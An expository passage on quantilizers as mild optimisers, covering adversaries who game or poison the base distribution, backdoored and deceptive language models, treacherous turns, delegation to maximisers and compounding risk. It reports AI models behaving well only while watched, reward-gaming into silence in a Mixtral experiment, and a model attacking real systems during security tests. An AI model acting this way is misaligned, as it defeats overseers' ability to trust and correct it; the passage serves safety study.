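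The service also doesn't need the measurement if it has another reason to think the publisher's reach is limited. If the publisher can spoil at most a share r of γ, by at most d marks per plan, then the average hidden loss is at most r·d under γ and at most r·d/q for the quantilizer. For workbooks that appear in 1% of plans and can lose a student up to 20 marks, the quantilizer's limit is 2 marks at q = 0.1.

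The order of moves also matters, because the imaginary opponent knows the rule but not which action the quantilizer will draw. Suppose the publisher can edit its online workbooks at any time and finds out which plan a student has received. If teachers propose that plan once in a million times, ruining it adds almost nothing to the average cost under γ, but the student loses the full 20 marks. The random draw gives no protection against a publisher who can do this to any plan. The service could prevent this by saving a copy of every workbook before drawing a plan.

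### How much an opponent can capture

Garrabrant notes that an adversary can manipulate a few cases with extreme proxy values more easily than it can manipulate all of them. To capture a maximiser, the publisher needs only one plan with the highest score. To capture a quantilizer, it also needs its plans to be common under γ. If they make up a share r of γ and outrank all the others, the earlier formula for bad actions gives

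share of choices captured = min(1, r/q).

| Publisher's share of γ | Imitation | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 | q = 0.001 | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A smaller q makes the service easier to capture. To control half of its choices, the publisher needs 5% of γ when q is 0.1, but only 0.05% when q is 0.001. Best-of-N is slightly harder to capture than a quantilizer with q = 1/N, because the N samples may not include any of the publisher's plans. With 1% of γ, the publisher captures 63% of the choices under best-of-100 and all of them under a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

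Lotteries for citizens' assemblies have a similar problem, because volunteers can misreport their characteristics to improve their chances of selection. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) recounts an earlier finding that, under two existing selection rules, manipulators could raise their chances almost to 1 as the pool of volunteers grew. A rule that minimized the largest departure from equal chances resisted manipulation as well as any rule could, but it typically left many volunteers with no chance of selection. A quantilizer makes a similar tradeoff, since it caps how far any action's probability can rise above its probability under γ but gives most actions no chance.

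Garrabrant tentatively suggests dealing with adversaries by choosing a very simple proxy and optimising it so hard that they have little or no control over which option wins, which is almost the opposite of quantilizing. Suppose the proxy is how soon a plan gets people to Mars. Attaching somebody's private project to a plan would slow it down, so a maximiser would prefer the same plan without the project. A quantilizer would keep both versions if both scored high enough. Garrabrant stresses that maximising such a proxy is not a good idea, partly because the fastest rocket would probably accelerate too hard for humans to survive, which is an extremal failure.

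### The cut-off as a target

A quantilizer's sharp cut-off gives opponents an obvious place to concentrate their efforts. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* gives the example of a tax that takes 10% of a person's income if it is below some threshold and 15% of their entire income if it is above. People with incomes near the threshold have a strong reason to stay below it.

*Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) examines this problem in lotteries where reviewers score candidates and chance decides among some of them. In existing designs, an arbitrarily small change in a score can move a candidate into or out of the lottery. The paper proposes a rule under which a small change in a score can change anyone's chances only slightly.

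A quantilizer could adopt the same idea and keep its probability cap. Suppose two plans have nearly equal scores, each makes up 1% of γ, and the cut-off for q = 0.1 falls between them. If the lower plan's publisher adds a fraction of a mark to its score, the plans swap places and its chance of selection jumps from 0 to 10%. The service could instead give the top 5% of γ ten times its usual probability, then reduce the multiple steadily until it reaches zero at the top 15%. The swap would then raise the plan's chance only from 4.5% to 5.5%. If scores follow a standard normal distribution, the gradual cut-off lowers the average U only from 1.75 to 1.73.

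Smoothing helps mainly against opponents who can change scores only slightly. If a publisher can move its plans from the bottom of the ranking to the top, and those plans make up 5% of γ or less, it captures as many choices as it would without smoothing. If they make up 10% of γ, it captures 87.5% of the choices, compared with all of them without smoothing.

In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) suggests limiting maximisation by using a metric as a standard to meet, which is similar to quantilizing. But Manheim also warns that people may treat the standard as a new target. After regulators limited flight crews' working hours, airlines tried to schedule their crews as close to the limit as possible. A quantilizer's cut-off can create more pressure to game the metric than a fixed standard does, because it rises with everyone's scores. If every publisher finds a way to add 5 marks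 to its predictions, the same plans pass as before, and any publisher who stops gaming falls below the cut-off.

### Opponents who respond to the rule

Campbell's law holds that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it. The publisher described earlier, who promotes plans with a large product of sales and program error (W · X), comes from Manheim and Garrabrant's model of this law. In the model, the publisher picks what to promote after seeing how the service ranks plans.

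They don't apply the model to quantilizers, but a simple version is easy to work out. Suppose V, X and W are independent and each follow a standard normal distribution, and the publisher persuades teachers to drop every plan for which W · X is negative. Average sales under γ are the same as before, so a check of the average would find nothing unusual. But plans with positive errors now always have above-average sales. A plan that makes the cut has a positive error with probability 1 − q/2, which gives

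E_Q[W] = 0.80 · (1 − q),

measured in standard deviations above the average. The publisher gains nothing under imitation, 0.40 at q = 0.5 and 0.72 at q = 0.1. Since the most it could gain is 0.80, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 prevents only a tenth of the manipulation.

This matters to students if the extra sales reduce their learning, which Garrabrant considers natural because the two goals compete for the same resources. Suppose each standard deviation of extra sales reduces learning by 0.5 units in a way the program can't detect. With ordinary noise alone, the quantilizer with q = 0.1 had an average V of 1.24, and the publisher now lowers that by 0.36. The loss is hard to find by testing γ, because plans with low sales are better than they look by as much as plans with high sales are worse, so the service would have to add up the losses separately from the gains.

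In the cobra effect, the service itself pays others to raise the proxy, and the cap can weaken their incentive to cheat. Suppose 100 teachers each submit one plan, γ gives all the plans equal probability, and the teacher whose plan is used earns a fee. Gaming the program could raise a teacher's chance of the fee to 100% under a maximiser, but only to 10% under a quantilizer with q = 0.1. Under the quantilizer, a teacher would have no reason to spend more than a tenth of the fee on gaming the program.

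The cap doesn't help if the service pays every teacher according to predicted score, since the payment no longer depends on the draw. In the earlier example of a program with a bug, 1% of plans had enormous errors, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 had an average V of 1.62. Now suppose each teacher looks through 1,000 such plans and submits the one with the highest score. Fewer than one teacher in 20,000 would fail to find a plan affected by the bug, so almost all of γ would consist of those plans. Average V would then be about zero at every q, including q = 1, because the teachers would have maximised the score before the quantilizer drew a plan.

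Manheim and Garrabrant call this a non-causal cobra effect, because the teachers only select among existing plans. In a normal cobra effect, the people who receive the incentive change something that the designers had overlooked or assumed would stay constant. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* mentions executives at Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, who received bonuses for reporting higher earnings and inflated their statements. For the tutoring service, the equivalent would be teachers starting to leak exams. If the payments raised the share of teachers who leak from 0.2% to 10%, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would go from leaking 2% of the time to always leaking.

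### Opponents who change the base distribution

An opponent who can influence γ can make its own share r larger. Manheim's *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes two ways to corrupt the data that a system learns from: adding false evidence (*input spoofing*) and hiding true evidence (*input filtering*). Both can help a publisher, but designers might watch for added plans and overlook missing ones. If a publisher's plans make up 1% of γ and it gets half of all the other plans removed, its share rises to nearly 2%. At q = 0.1, it would then capture about 20% of the choices instead of 10%.

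Manheim also describes *goal co-option*, in which the opponent controls the system that the victim runs on. The cap doesn't help there, because the opponent can replace the action after the quantilizer draws it.

The danger is greater when γ is a language model trained on text from many sources. Souly, Rando and colleagues (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025) and Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, 2026) found that a tiny share of planted text can change a language model's behaviour, although further training on clean data weakened the effect.

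An opponent's share of the training data is therefore a poor estimate of r. The capture formula depends on how often the model produces the opponent's preferred action in the situation where the quantilizer uses the model, which could be far more often than the planted text appears in the data. The designers would have to estimate r from the model's outputs in that situation, since samples from other situations might not reveal the problem.

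### A base distribution with aims of its own

The opponent may sometimes be the source of γ. As an example of adversarial Goodhart, Garrabrant gives the *treacherous turn*, in which an AI does what people want while it is too weak to take over, then pursues its own aims once it has enough power. The proxy is good behaviour during training, and the goal is good behaviour at all times. An AI with other aims has a reason to satisfy the proxy, so good behaviour during training stops being evidence of good behaviour later.

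If such a model supplies γ, the designers can't rely on their measurements. They might draw 200 plans, find no harm in any of them and set k to zero. The cost bound would still hold for the γ the model produces when nobody is checking, but the average hidden cost of that γ could be enormous, so even imitating it would be unsafe. The model also wouldn't have to misbehave often. With q = 0.01, it could control every choice a quantilizer makes by producing harmful, top-ranked plans in 1% of its samples, while the other 99% looked ordinary.

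Jermyn describes a milder version in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*. A model that has learned to imitate people might occasionally imitate a deceptive AI that is pretending to be a good and very capable person. As q shrinks, the quantilizer favours more capable and less likely agents, so it becomes more likely to pick a sample that imitates the deceptive AI. If one sample in 10,000 were like this and these samples ranked first, the quantilizer would pick them 0.1% of the time at q = 0.1 and 10% at q = 0.001. Asking the model to imitate an unusually capable person could increase the risk before the quantilizer selects anything.

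A commenter on Jermyn's post suggested improving γ gradually instead, by feeding the model's outputs back into its training so that its standard for a good result rises over time. Improving smoothly from ordinary human ability might avoid a sudden switch to imitating an AI. Jermyn thought this was better than asking directly for superhuman work, but didn't find it very reassuring, because a continuous path could also lead from an average human to a very dangerous model.

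### Secrecy, an early γ and randomness

The simplest defense against gaming is to keep the proxy secret. Garrabrant thinks this may work against adversaries of ordinary intelligence but is unlikely to work against a superintelligent one. Manheim points out that secrecy also weakens over time, because people can infer what a metric measures from who gets rewarded. A quantilizer's choices would give similar clues about its proxy. If a type of plan makes up 1% of γ and ranks highest on the proxy, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would choose it about ten times in 100 decisions, whereas imitation would choose it about once. Secrecy works better for a metric that the designers use once and then replace, as examiners do with test questions.

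Secrecy can even make decisions worse. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, studied people who try to learn a hidden rule, such as a credit-scoring formula, so they can game it. They found a condition under which hiding the rule leads to more prediction errors than publishing it. According to the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), secrecy can either increase or reduce errors.

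*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) considers applicants who know only the rules used in the past and respond to a weighted average of them. Applicants who misjudge the current rule may alter their records for no benefit, leaving the decision-maker with records that many different applicants could have produced. If each older rule counts for 90% as much as the one that followed it, the worst-case number of mistakes can be roughly ten times as high as under a published rule. Shao, Xie and Yang proved this for rules that don't randomise, so it may not carry over to a quantilizer.

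Designers could also fix γ before their opponents have a reason to interfere. The tutoring service could use only plans teachers wrote before anyone knew about the ranking program. Publishers couldn't insert new plans, but they could still change the workbooks the old plans rely on. The old plans would also become less suitable as the exam changed. Fixing γ doesn't help if an opponent anticipated the system and had already influenced the data.

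The same order of moves can protect the proxy. Manheim uses the term *post-hoc specification* for choosing part of the metric only after everyone has acted. The service could collect all the plans first and then decide how much weight the program gives each feature. Manheim warns that people may see this as unfair, and that it gives whoever chooses the weights an opportunity for corruption.

Randomness has stronger theoretical support. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, proved that when people game a published rule, the best randomised rule is at least as accurate as the best fixed rule. It is more accurate if the best fixed rule still makes mistakes and there are two equally good rules that people can't game in the same way.

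A quantilizer doesn't automatically get this benefit. It picks actions at random but ranks them by a single proxy, so a publisher knows which score to raise. The service could get closer to Geary and Gouk's result by choosing at random between two prediction programs before each decision. Suppose q = 0.1 and the publisher's plans make up 1% of γ and can make the cut-off under either program, but not both. The publisher would then capture 5% of the choices instead of 10%. If the same plans could fool both programs, the publisher would still capture 10%.

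The designers must also keep randomising after it has discouraged gaming. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, observed that a randomised rule is not a stable best response for the decision-maker. Once the lottery has discouraged publishers from gaming the program, the service can trust the top-ranked plan more and is tempted to use it every time. If publishers expect this, they have a reason to game the program again. A quantilizer therefore needs a q that its operators can't quietly lower. Braverman and Garg note that it is hard to hold institutions to a particular random rule, and suggest that adding noise to the information they receive may be easier.

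## What if the base distribution contains catastrophic actions?

A quantilizer can be more dangerous than imitation. If γ contains catastrophic actions and the proxy ranks them highly, the quantilizer keeps them and discards harmless actions, which makes each catastrophic action more likely. No choice of q removes these actions, so designers need to know a good deal about γ before they trust it.

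### What it means to trust γ

Trusting γ means expecting its average harm to be low, taking into account both how large and how likely each harm is. It isn't enough that a typical action is harmless or that the people behind γ mean well.

One group of teachers is careless, and one in ten of their plans has a flaw that loses a student 10 marks. Another group is reckless, and one in a million of their plans does damage that the designers consider as bad as losing a million marks, while the rest are harmless. Both groups have an average hidden cost of 1 mark, so the cost bound is the same for both.

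If the harmful plans rank highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does much worse with the reckless teachers than with the careless ones. With the careless teachers, every plan it keeps has the flaw, so the average loss rises to its maximum of 10 marks. With the reckless teachers, the chance of catastrophe rises to 1 in 10,000 and the average loss to 100 marks. This is because a very rare catastrophe can become 1/q = 100 times as common, while a flaw already present in a tenth of γ can become at most ten times as common.

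Rare catastrophes are also the hardest harms to measure. Suppose the designers would accept one catastrophe per million decisions and want to use q = 0.01. Then at most 1 in 100 million actions drawn from γ can be catastrophic. To be 95% confident of this from samples alone, the designers would need about 300 million samples with no catastrophes, and they would have to be able to recognise a catastrophe if one came up. In practice, they must rely mostly on other knowledge, such as what people in a given job are able and willing to do.

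### How ranking changes the risk

The next table uses the min(1, p/q) formula for catastrophes that score higher than everything else in γ.

| Chance under γ (imitation) | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 | q = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | Certain | Certain |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million |

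A maximiser choosing from the same actions would cause a catastrophe every time, in every row.

Quantilizing does not make catastrophic actions more likely if they score no better than other actions. If their scores have the same distribution as those of other actions, a quantilizer keeps the same share of both, so the risk stays at p for every q. If they all score below the cut-off, the risk falls to zero.

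Many cases lie in between. Suppose ordinary scores follow a standard normal distribution, and catastrophic actions have the same spread but average one standard deviation higher. Quantilizing multiplies the probability of catastrophic actions by about 3.9 at q = 0.1, 9 at q = 0.01 and 18 at q = 0.001. If they average one standard deviation lower instead, quantilizing at q = 0.01 cuts their probability to about 4% of its level under γ.

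Accidents are often in this safer group, because a plan that gets a student hurt on a school trip is not especially likely to have a high predicted exam score. Shortcuts are more dangerous. MIRI gives the example of a system meant to cure cancer that lowers cancer rates by increasing the rate of another fatal illness. Cohen and colleagues also cite earlier work in which reward-maximising policies tended to seek power, because power helps with many goals. Actions that seize control could therefore rank highly on many proxies.

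### Rare disasters in human behaviour

Records of human decisions contain disasters too. Suppose a firm builds the base distribution γ from the decisions of professional traders and uses reported profit as the proxy. One decision in 10,000 is a fraud that produces a higher reported profit than any honest trade could. An imitator commits this fraud as often as the traders do, but a quantilizer with q = 0.001 commits it in one decision out of ten.

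The records may also understate how costly the fraud would be if a machine committed it. If auditors and colleagues usually caught it early, that is partly why its average cost under γ was low. The same fraud would cost more if committed by a quantilizer that trades faster than anyone can check.

### Large effects in both directions

Taylor identified a subtler problem with ordinary actions. Because of butterfly effects (small causes with large and distant consequences), most of what people do may turn out very well or very badly in the long run. The good and bad effects may cancel out under γ, but a quantilizer may keep most of the bad ones and lose the good ones.

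This would happen, for example, if proxy scores followed a standard normal distribution and every action also had a long-run effect that the proxy ignores. If those effects are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 1,000, and only harmful ones count as costs, the average hidden cost under γ is about 399. The cost bound for q = 0.1 is then about 3,990, which is useless as a guarantee when the expected proxy gain is 1.75.

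However, if the long-run effects are unrelated to the proxy, they still average zero among the kept actions, and the quantilizer gets its full gain of 1.75. Harm requires a link between the two. For example, a plan might raise the next exam score by drilling students until they hate the subject. In this model, a correlation of just −0.001 between proxy score and long-run effect cancels the gain at every q. At −0.01, the quantilizer with q = 0.1 gains 1.75 now but loses 17.5 in the long run. A correlation of +0.01 would add 17.5 in the long run.

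Detecting a correlation of 0.001 would take several million observations of effects that may not appear for decades. Butterfly effects therefore remove the guarantee, but they don't make a bad result inevitable. Imitation avoids the problem because it keeps good and bad effects in their original proportions, at least if the machine's actions have the same consequences as a person's. Carey considers unlimited hidden effects in both directions the right model for a fully general autonomous task, and is somewhat reassured that imitation is theoretically safe in that case.

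### A uniform base distribution

Designers who don't trust human behaviour might instead give equal weight to every possible strategy. One critic argued that this turns a quantilizer back into a maximiser with a short output. Suppose each strategy is a computer program and γ generates programs by choosing bits at random. A quantilizer then does about as well, on any proxy, as a perfect maximiser limited to strategies about log₂(1/q) bits long. That length is roughly 10 bits for q = 0.001 and 20 bits for q = 0.000001.

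Random bits produce any particular n-bit program with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the best n-bit strategy makes up about that share of γ. A quantilizer that keeps no more than this share therefore keeps only strategies that score at least as well. Conversely, a maximiser can refer to strategies by their position in a long pseudo-random list. About one in every 2ⁿ strategies on the list belongs to the top 2⁻ⁿ, so one should appear within the first few multiples of 2ⁿ entries, and its position takes only about n bits to specify. Both steps ignore a constant number of extra bits.

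The critic considered quantilizers a failure for this reason. The critic thought MIRI had already looked at controlling an AI by restricting its inputs and outputs and was not satisfied with that approach.

But γ doesn't have to be uniform. Nearly all random motor commands would leave a humanoid robot twitching on the floor, so a quantilizer with a uniform γ would need a tiny q to make coffee. A commenter suggested letting people control the robot with a joystick and learning γ from their attempts. If people succeed half the time, a quantilizer with q = 0.25 would do better than they do. This quantilizer would be equivalent to a human imitator whose random seed is chosen by a maximiser that outputs 2 bits.

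The bit count measures how strongly a quantilizer selects, but the result also depends on what it selects from. Two bits of selection among human attempts to make coffee can do much less harm than two bits of selection among programs, unless the human attempts include a disaster. The commenter noted that the two designs still differ, because a powerful maximiser behind a two-bit output might find another way to affect the world, such as attacking its own hardware, and a simple sampler would be less likely to.

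*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* points to another problem with a uniform γ. Under the conditions it studies, random behaviour is safe, and the danger comes from extraordinary competence. A quantilizer over random strategies would therefore be safe but useless if q were large. Making q small enough to find competent strategies would leave only the proxy to distinguish good ones from catastrophic ones.

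### Errors in a learned imitation

A model of human behaviour can assign probability to catastrophic actions that no human would take. Training penalises a predictive model mainly for assigning too little probability to what people do, so it barely penalises a small probability on actions they never take. If the model gives such an action a probability of 0.001, this adds only about 0.001 to the KL divergence that training minimises. But a quantilizer with q = 0.001 takes that action every time if it ranks highest.

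Cohen and colleagues explain why the problem persists in new situations, however much data the model has. They study an ideal predictor that assigns an initial weight to every computable hypothesis about the person it imitates, halving the weight for each extra bit in the hypothesis's program. For any such hypothesis, there is another that behaves identically until some unprecedented event occurs, then pursues the proxy as effectively as possible. If the second program is Δ bits longer, it starts with 2^(−Δ) times the first's weight. Both have made the same predictions so far, so the data doesn't change their relative weights. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that are still unprecedented, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

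For a quantilizer that chooses whole policies, how much this matters depends on Δ. If Δ is 20, the predictor must assign proxy-maximising behaviour a probability of at least about one in a million after the event. If the probability is at that minimum, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would choose such behaviour at most about once in 10,000 cases. If Δ is 100, the minimum is negligible for any practical q. A quantilizer with a moderate q is therefore much safer here than an agent with a large KL allowance, but real models may assign harmful behaviour a probability far above the minimum.

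Cohen and colleagues showed how this can happen in an experiment with the language model Mixtral. They trained agents to play a teacher in a written conversation and rewarded them when the student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral wrote the student's lines and also served as the base policy. They capped the agents' total KL divergence from the base policy at 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

Both kinds of agent drifted towards saying nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral, which earned half the maximum reward, and after a few silent turns, Mixtral itself assigned a high probability to more silence. Switching to silence used up much of the KL allowance, but staying silent added little divergence. Longer conversations therefore gave no protection, although they lowered the average divergence per word. In pairwise comparisons, GPT-3.5-turbo chose plain Mixtral's conversations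 over those of the 10-nat agents 85% of the time and over those of the 20-nat agents 89%.

For comparison, a quantilizer over whole conversations has a KL divergence of log(1/q), so 10 nats corresponds to a q of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the model made this behaviour more common than it is among people. Silence is a mild failure, but the same error could make a worse action more common too.

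If γ comes from a deployed model, the model's record is also evidence of how likely γ is to produce catastrophic actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) searched about 481 million transcripts and found four incidents of Claude models breaking into real systems during security tests. But in a simulation of the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. A quantilizer samples from γ in the situation it faces, so in a situation like that one, the 80% rate matters more than how rare such incidents are overall.

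The choice of model also matters. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (2026), describes replays of another security test from a chosen point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began an attack on a real software project in 83% of the replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

### Handing the decision to a maximiser

Delegation can defeat the probability cap. A quantilizer that builds a maximiser has taken one action from γ, but the maximiser can choose actions that γ would almost never produce. The cost bound still holds if the cost of building the maximiser includes everything the maximiser does afterwards, but that cost could be enormous.

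Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) raised this problem for satisficers, and a commenter there gives an example in which a satisficer can reach its target only by becoming a maximiser. Sally is a satisficer who wants an expected 9 paperclips from a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and then 10 if she turns down the 9. A satisficer would accept the 9, so her expected total would be only 8.5. A maximiser would wait for the 10, for an expected total of 9.

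MIRI's answer, that a quantilizer will seldom delegate, holds only if delegation is rare enough under γ. If people delegate one task in 100 to an optimising program, and delegating gets the highest predicted score, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 delegates every task.

People may delegate more often as it gets easier. The forum entry *Mild optimization* observes that a sufficiently capable person who wants to avoid effort might eventually build an artificial general intelligence to do the work. A γ based on such people would include the step the designers wanted to rule out. Old records would contain less delegation but be less useful for new tasks.

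A simple ban on delegation would be hard to define, because there are many small ways to add optimisation. Even setting a thermostat adds some, since the thermostat then regulates the room towards a particular temperature. A system can also add optimisation within its own reasoning, where taking the best candidate at some step may be as easy as taking a good one at random. *Mild optimization* suggests that building another agent might be acceptable if that agent optimised no harder than the first. This would require measuring how hard each agent optimises.

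### Changing q, filtering γ and asking for help

The simplest remedy is a larger q. Raising q from 0.01 to 0.1 cuts the risk of a very rare, top-ranked catastrophe tenfold, but also lowers the average proxy score. No q can bring that risk below p, so if p is too high, the designers need a different γ or a better proxy.

Filtering catastrophic actions out of γ lowers p. If catastrophes make up 1 in 10,000 actions and a filter catches 99% of them, the maximum risk at q = 0.01 falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000. The designers should apply the filter before they rank the actions. If the quantilizer draws an action first and draws again whenever the filter rejects it, it spreads its choices over fewer actions. A filter that rejects half of the top-ranked actions would let each of the others become up to 2/q times as likely as under γ, double the usual cap of 1/q.

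A filter also has to recognise the harm. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, point out that even a superintelligent overseer provably cannot detect some hidden messages and planted software vulnerabilities by inspection. Filtering human records before training removes the disasters that people caused, but the trained model may still give some probability to disasters that were never in the records.

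Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator to deal with these errors. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the person and gives each action its lowest probability under any of them. For example, if three hypotheses give an action probabilities of 2%, 1% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability, the imitator asks the person for help. As long as the true hypothesis is in the set, the imitator is never more likely than the person to take any given action.

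Designers could use this imitator as γ. Capping each action's probability at 1/q times the imitator's would also keep it within 1/q times the person's, so the cost bound would apply relative to the person the designers trust. But if the imitator's probabilities added up to only 5%, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 could act at most half the time within the cap and would have to ask for help otherwise.

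*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) proves that an imitator of this kind asks for help less and less often, and that events that are unlikely when the person acts stay suitably unlikely when the imitator acts. But the ideal version needs far too much computation, and Cohen and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to approximate it. Even the ideal version can't rule out disasters that the person would sometimes cause.

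Another approach, from Kalai and colleagues, combines several models without knowing which are safe. Their algorithm picks one of k models at random and draws an output from it. It then calculates how likely each model was to produce that output, and averages the s lowest of these probabilities, where s is the number of models assumed to be safe. It accepts the output with probability equal to this average divided by the average over all k models. If it accepts nothing in R rounds, it refuses to answer. The chance of a harmful output is at most R times the average chance of one from the s safest models.

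For example, suppose two models each produce a catastrophe once in a million outputs and a third does so 10% of the time. Picking a model at random for each output gives a 3.3% chance of catastrophe. If these catastrophes rank highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 that samples from this mixture would cause one every time. With s = 2 and R = 10, the consensus method's risk is at most 1 in 100,000. If the quantilizer instead used the consensus method's outputs as γ, with refusal as one of the actions, its risk would be at most 1 in 1,000.

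*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) builds on this method with a version that records acceptance probabilities after failed rounds and excludes models it identifies as unsafe for the task.

Consensus helps most when models fail independently. A secret trigger that an attacker planted in one model probably won't work on the others, but Kalai and colleagues note that some jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) work on many models. The method also discards good ideas that only one model would produce, because the algorithm can't distinguish them from harmful outputs that only one model would produce. Even harmless models can assign very different probabilities to the same long text, and then the algorithm often returns no answer.

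## Does the protection last over many decisions?

The 1/q limit covers a single draw from γ. A system that quantilizes each of n decisions separately can make a harmful combination of actions up to (1/q)ⁿ times as likely as γ does. It can avoid this by drawing its whole course of action at once, but doing so gives up most of the benefit of selecting when the task is long. Unrelated risks also build up over time with either method.

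### One draw or several

Taylor illustrated the difference with two simple games. In each, an agent names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that number as its score. γ picks both numbers uniformly at random, and q is 12.5%.

If the agent quantilizes each game separately, both numbers fall between 0.875 and 1. If it quantilizes the pair, it keeps the eighth of pairs with the highest totals, which are those that add up to at least 1.5. For example, it would keep 0.6 and 0.95 as a pair, although 0.6 is below the cutoff for a single game.

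Suppose a pair does harm only when both numbers are above 0.875. Under γ, this happens one time in 64. With separate choices it happens every time, so the expected cost is multiplied by 64. With the joint choice it happens an eighth of the time, so the expected cost is multiplied by 8, which is the maximum for any hidden cost.

The separate choices score better, with an average total of 1.875 compared with 1.667 for the joint choice and 1 for imitation, because they select harder. A joint quantilizer with q = 1/64 has the same worst case as the separate choices and averages 1.882.

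The same reasoning applies to any number of decisions. Each separate choice can multiply the probability of its action by 1/q, so for a whole sequence

Q(a₁, …, aₙ) ≤ γ(a₁, …, aₙ)/qⁿ,

whereas a joint quantilizer keeps the limit at γ(a₁, …, aₙ)/q. The next table shows what the lower limit costs when q = 0.1, the scores of different decisions are independent and add up, and each follows a standard normal distribution under γ.

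| Decisions | Separate: average U per decision | Separate: worst-case multiple | Joint: average U per decision | Joint: worst-case multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.75 | 10 | 1.75 | 10 |
| 10 | 1.75 | 10 billion | 0.55 | 10 |
| 100 | 1.75 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 0.18 | 10 |

Good and bad luck mostly cancel over a long run, so even the best tenth of runs is only slightly better per decision than an average run. The designers could also keep making each choice separately and raise q until the total multiple came down to 10. For ten decisions, each choice would then keep 79% of γ, and the average U would be only 0.36.

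### When costs add up

Quantilizing each choice separately is much safer if the total harm is the sum of the harm from each action. The harm from each action can then grow by a factor of at most 1/q on average, so the same limit applies to the total, however many decisions there are. Harm might add up this way for a tutoring service that picks one plan for each of a thousand students who never meet.

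Taylor gave an example of how this assumption can fail. Every minute, an AI buys or sells one share of Google, and γ gives each option a probability of one half. Another computer records a 0 for each purchase and a 1 for each sale. After a million trades, the computer runs the resulting file as a program. If the AI chooses its trades so that the file contains the source code of a dangerous AI, the computer will run that code.

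No trade in this plan is more than twice as likely as it is under random trading (γ), so if the harm from each trade simply added up, the plan could do at most twice as much harm as random trading. But the plan's trades together always produce that particular file, which random trading would produce with a probability of 1 in 2^1,000,000.

Separate quantilizing is very unlikely to cause this disaster. A quantilizer that ranks each trade by its expected profit would spell out a program only if share prices happened to follow the right pattern. The example proves only that checking actions one at a time can approve a plan that is certain to end in disaster. Taylor left open whether some intermediate assumption about costs would permit separate quantilizing and still rule out the program.

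The danger is more realistic when the proxy rewards every step towards the harmful combination. Suppose a teacher sets one practice question a week for five weeks, choosing each time among ten equally likely questions, one of which will be on the exam. Seeing one exam question in advance does little harm, but seeing all five leaks the exam. Under γ, one student in 100,000 sees all five. If the tutoring service's program can predict which questions will come up, it ranks the exam question first every week. Separate quantilizing with q = 0.1 then leaks the whole exam to every student. A joint quantilizer with the same q would leak it to at most one student in 10,000.

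### Risks that build up

Even when costs do add up, they keep adding. Suppose one action in 100,000 under γ is catastrophic and these actions rank highest. By the formula for a single decision, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes one with probability 1 in 10,000. Over n independent decisions, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − p/q)ⁿ.

| Decisions | Imitation | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 |
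|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 63% | more than 99.99% |

The quantilizer reaches each level of risk after a tenth as many decisions as an agent that samples directly from the base distribution γ. To keep the risk below 1% over 10,000 decisions, the designers would need a γ in which at most one action in 10 million is catastrophic.

A joint draw does not solve this. About 9.5% of runs of 10,000 decisions contain a catastrophe under γ. If those runs have the highest total scores, a joint quantilizer with q = 0.1 keeps all of them, and the chance of a catastrophe is 95%, compared with 63% when each decision is quantilized separately. The expected number of catastrophes is 1 in both cases. Joint quantilizing protects against combinations of decisions that γ would almost never produce, but a long run with a single catastrophe is not that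 rare under γ.

Some actions also change every later decision. *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds new agents. Suppose people replace their decision procedure with a maximiser once in 100,000 decisions, and that action ranks highest. The table then gives the chance that the quantilizer has made the same change.

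### Limiting visits to states

Kosoy developed a version of quantilization, intermediate between these two approaches, for *Markov decision processes*, the standard model of a task with many steps. At each step, the agent's current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state.

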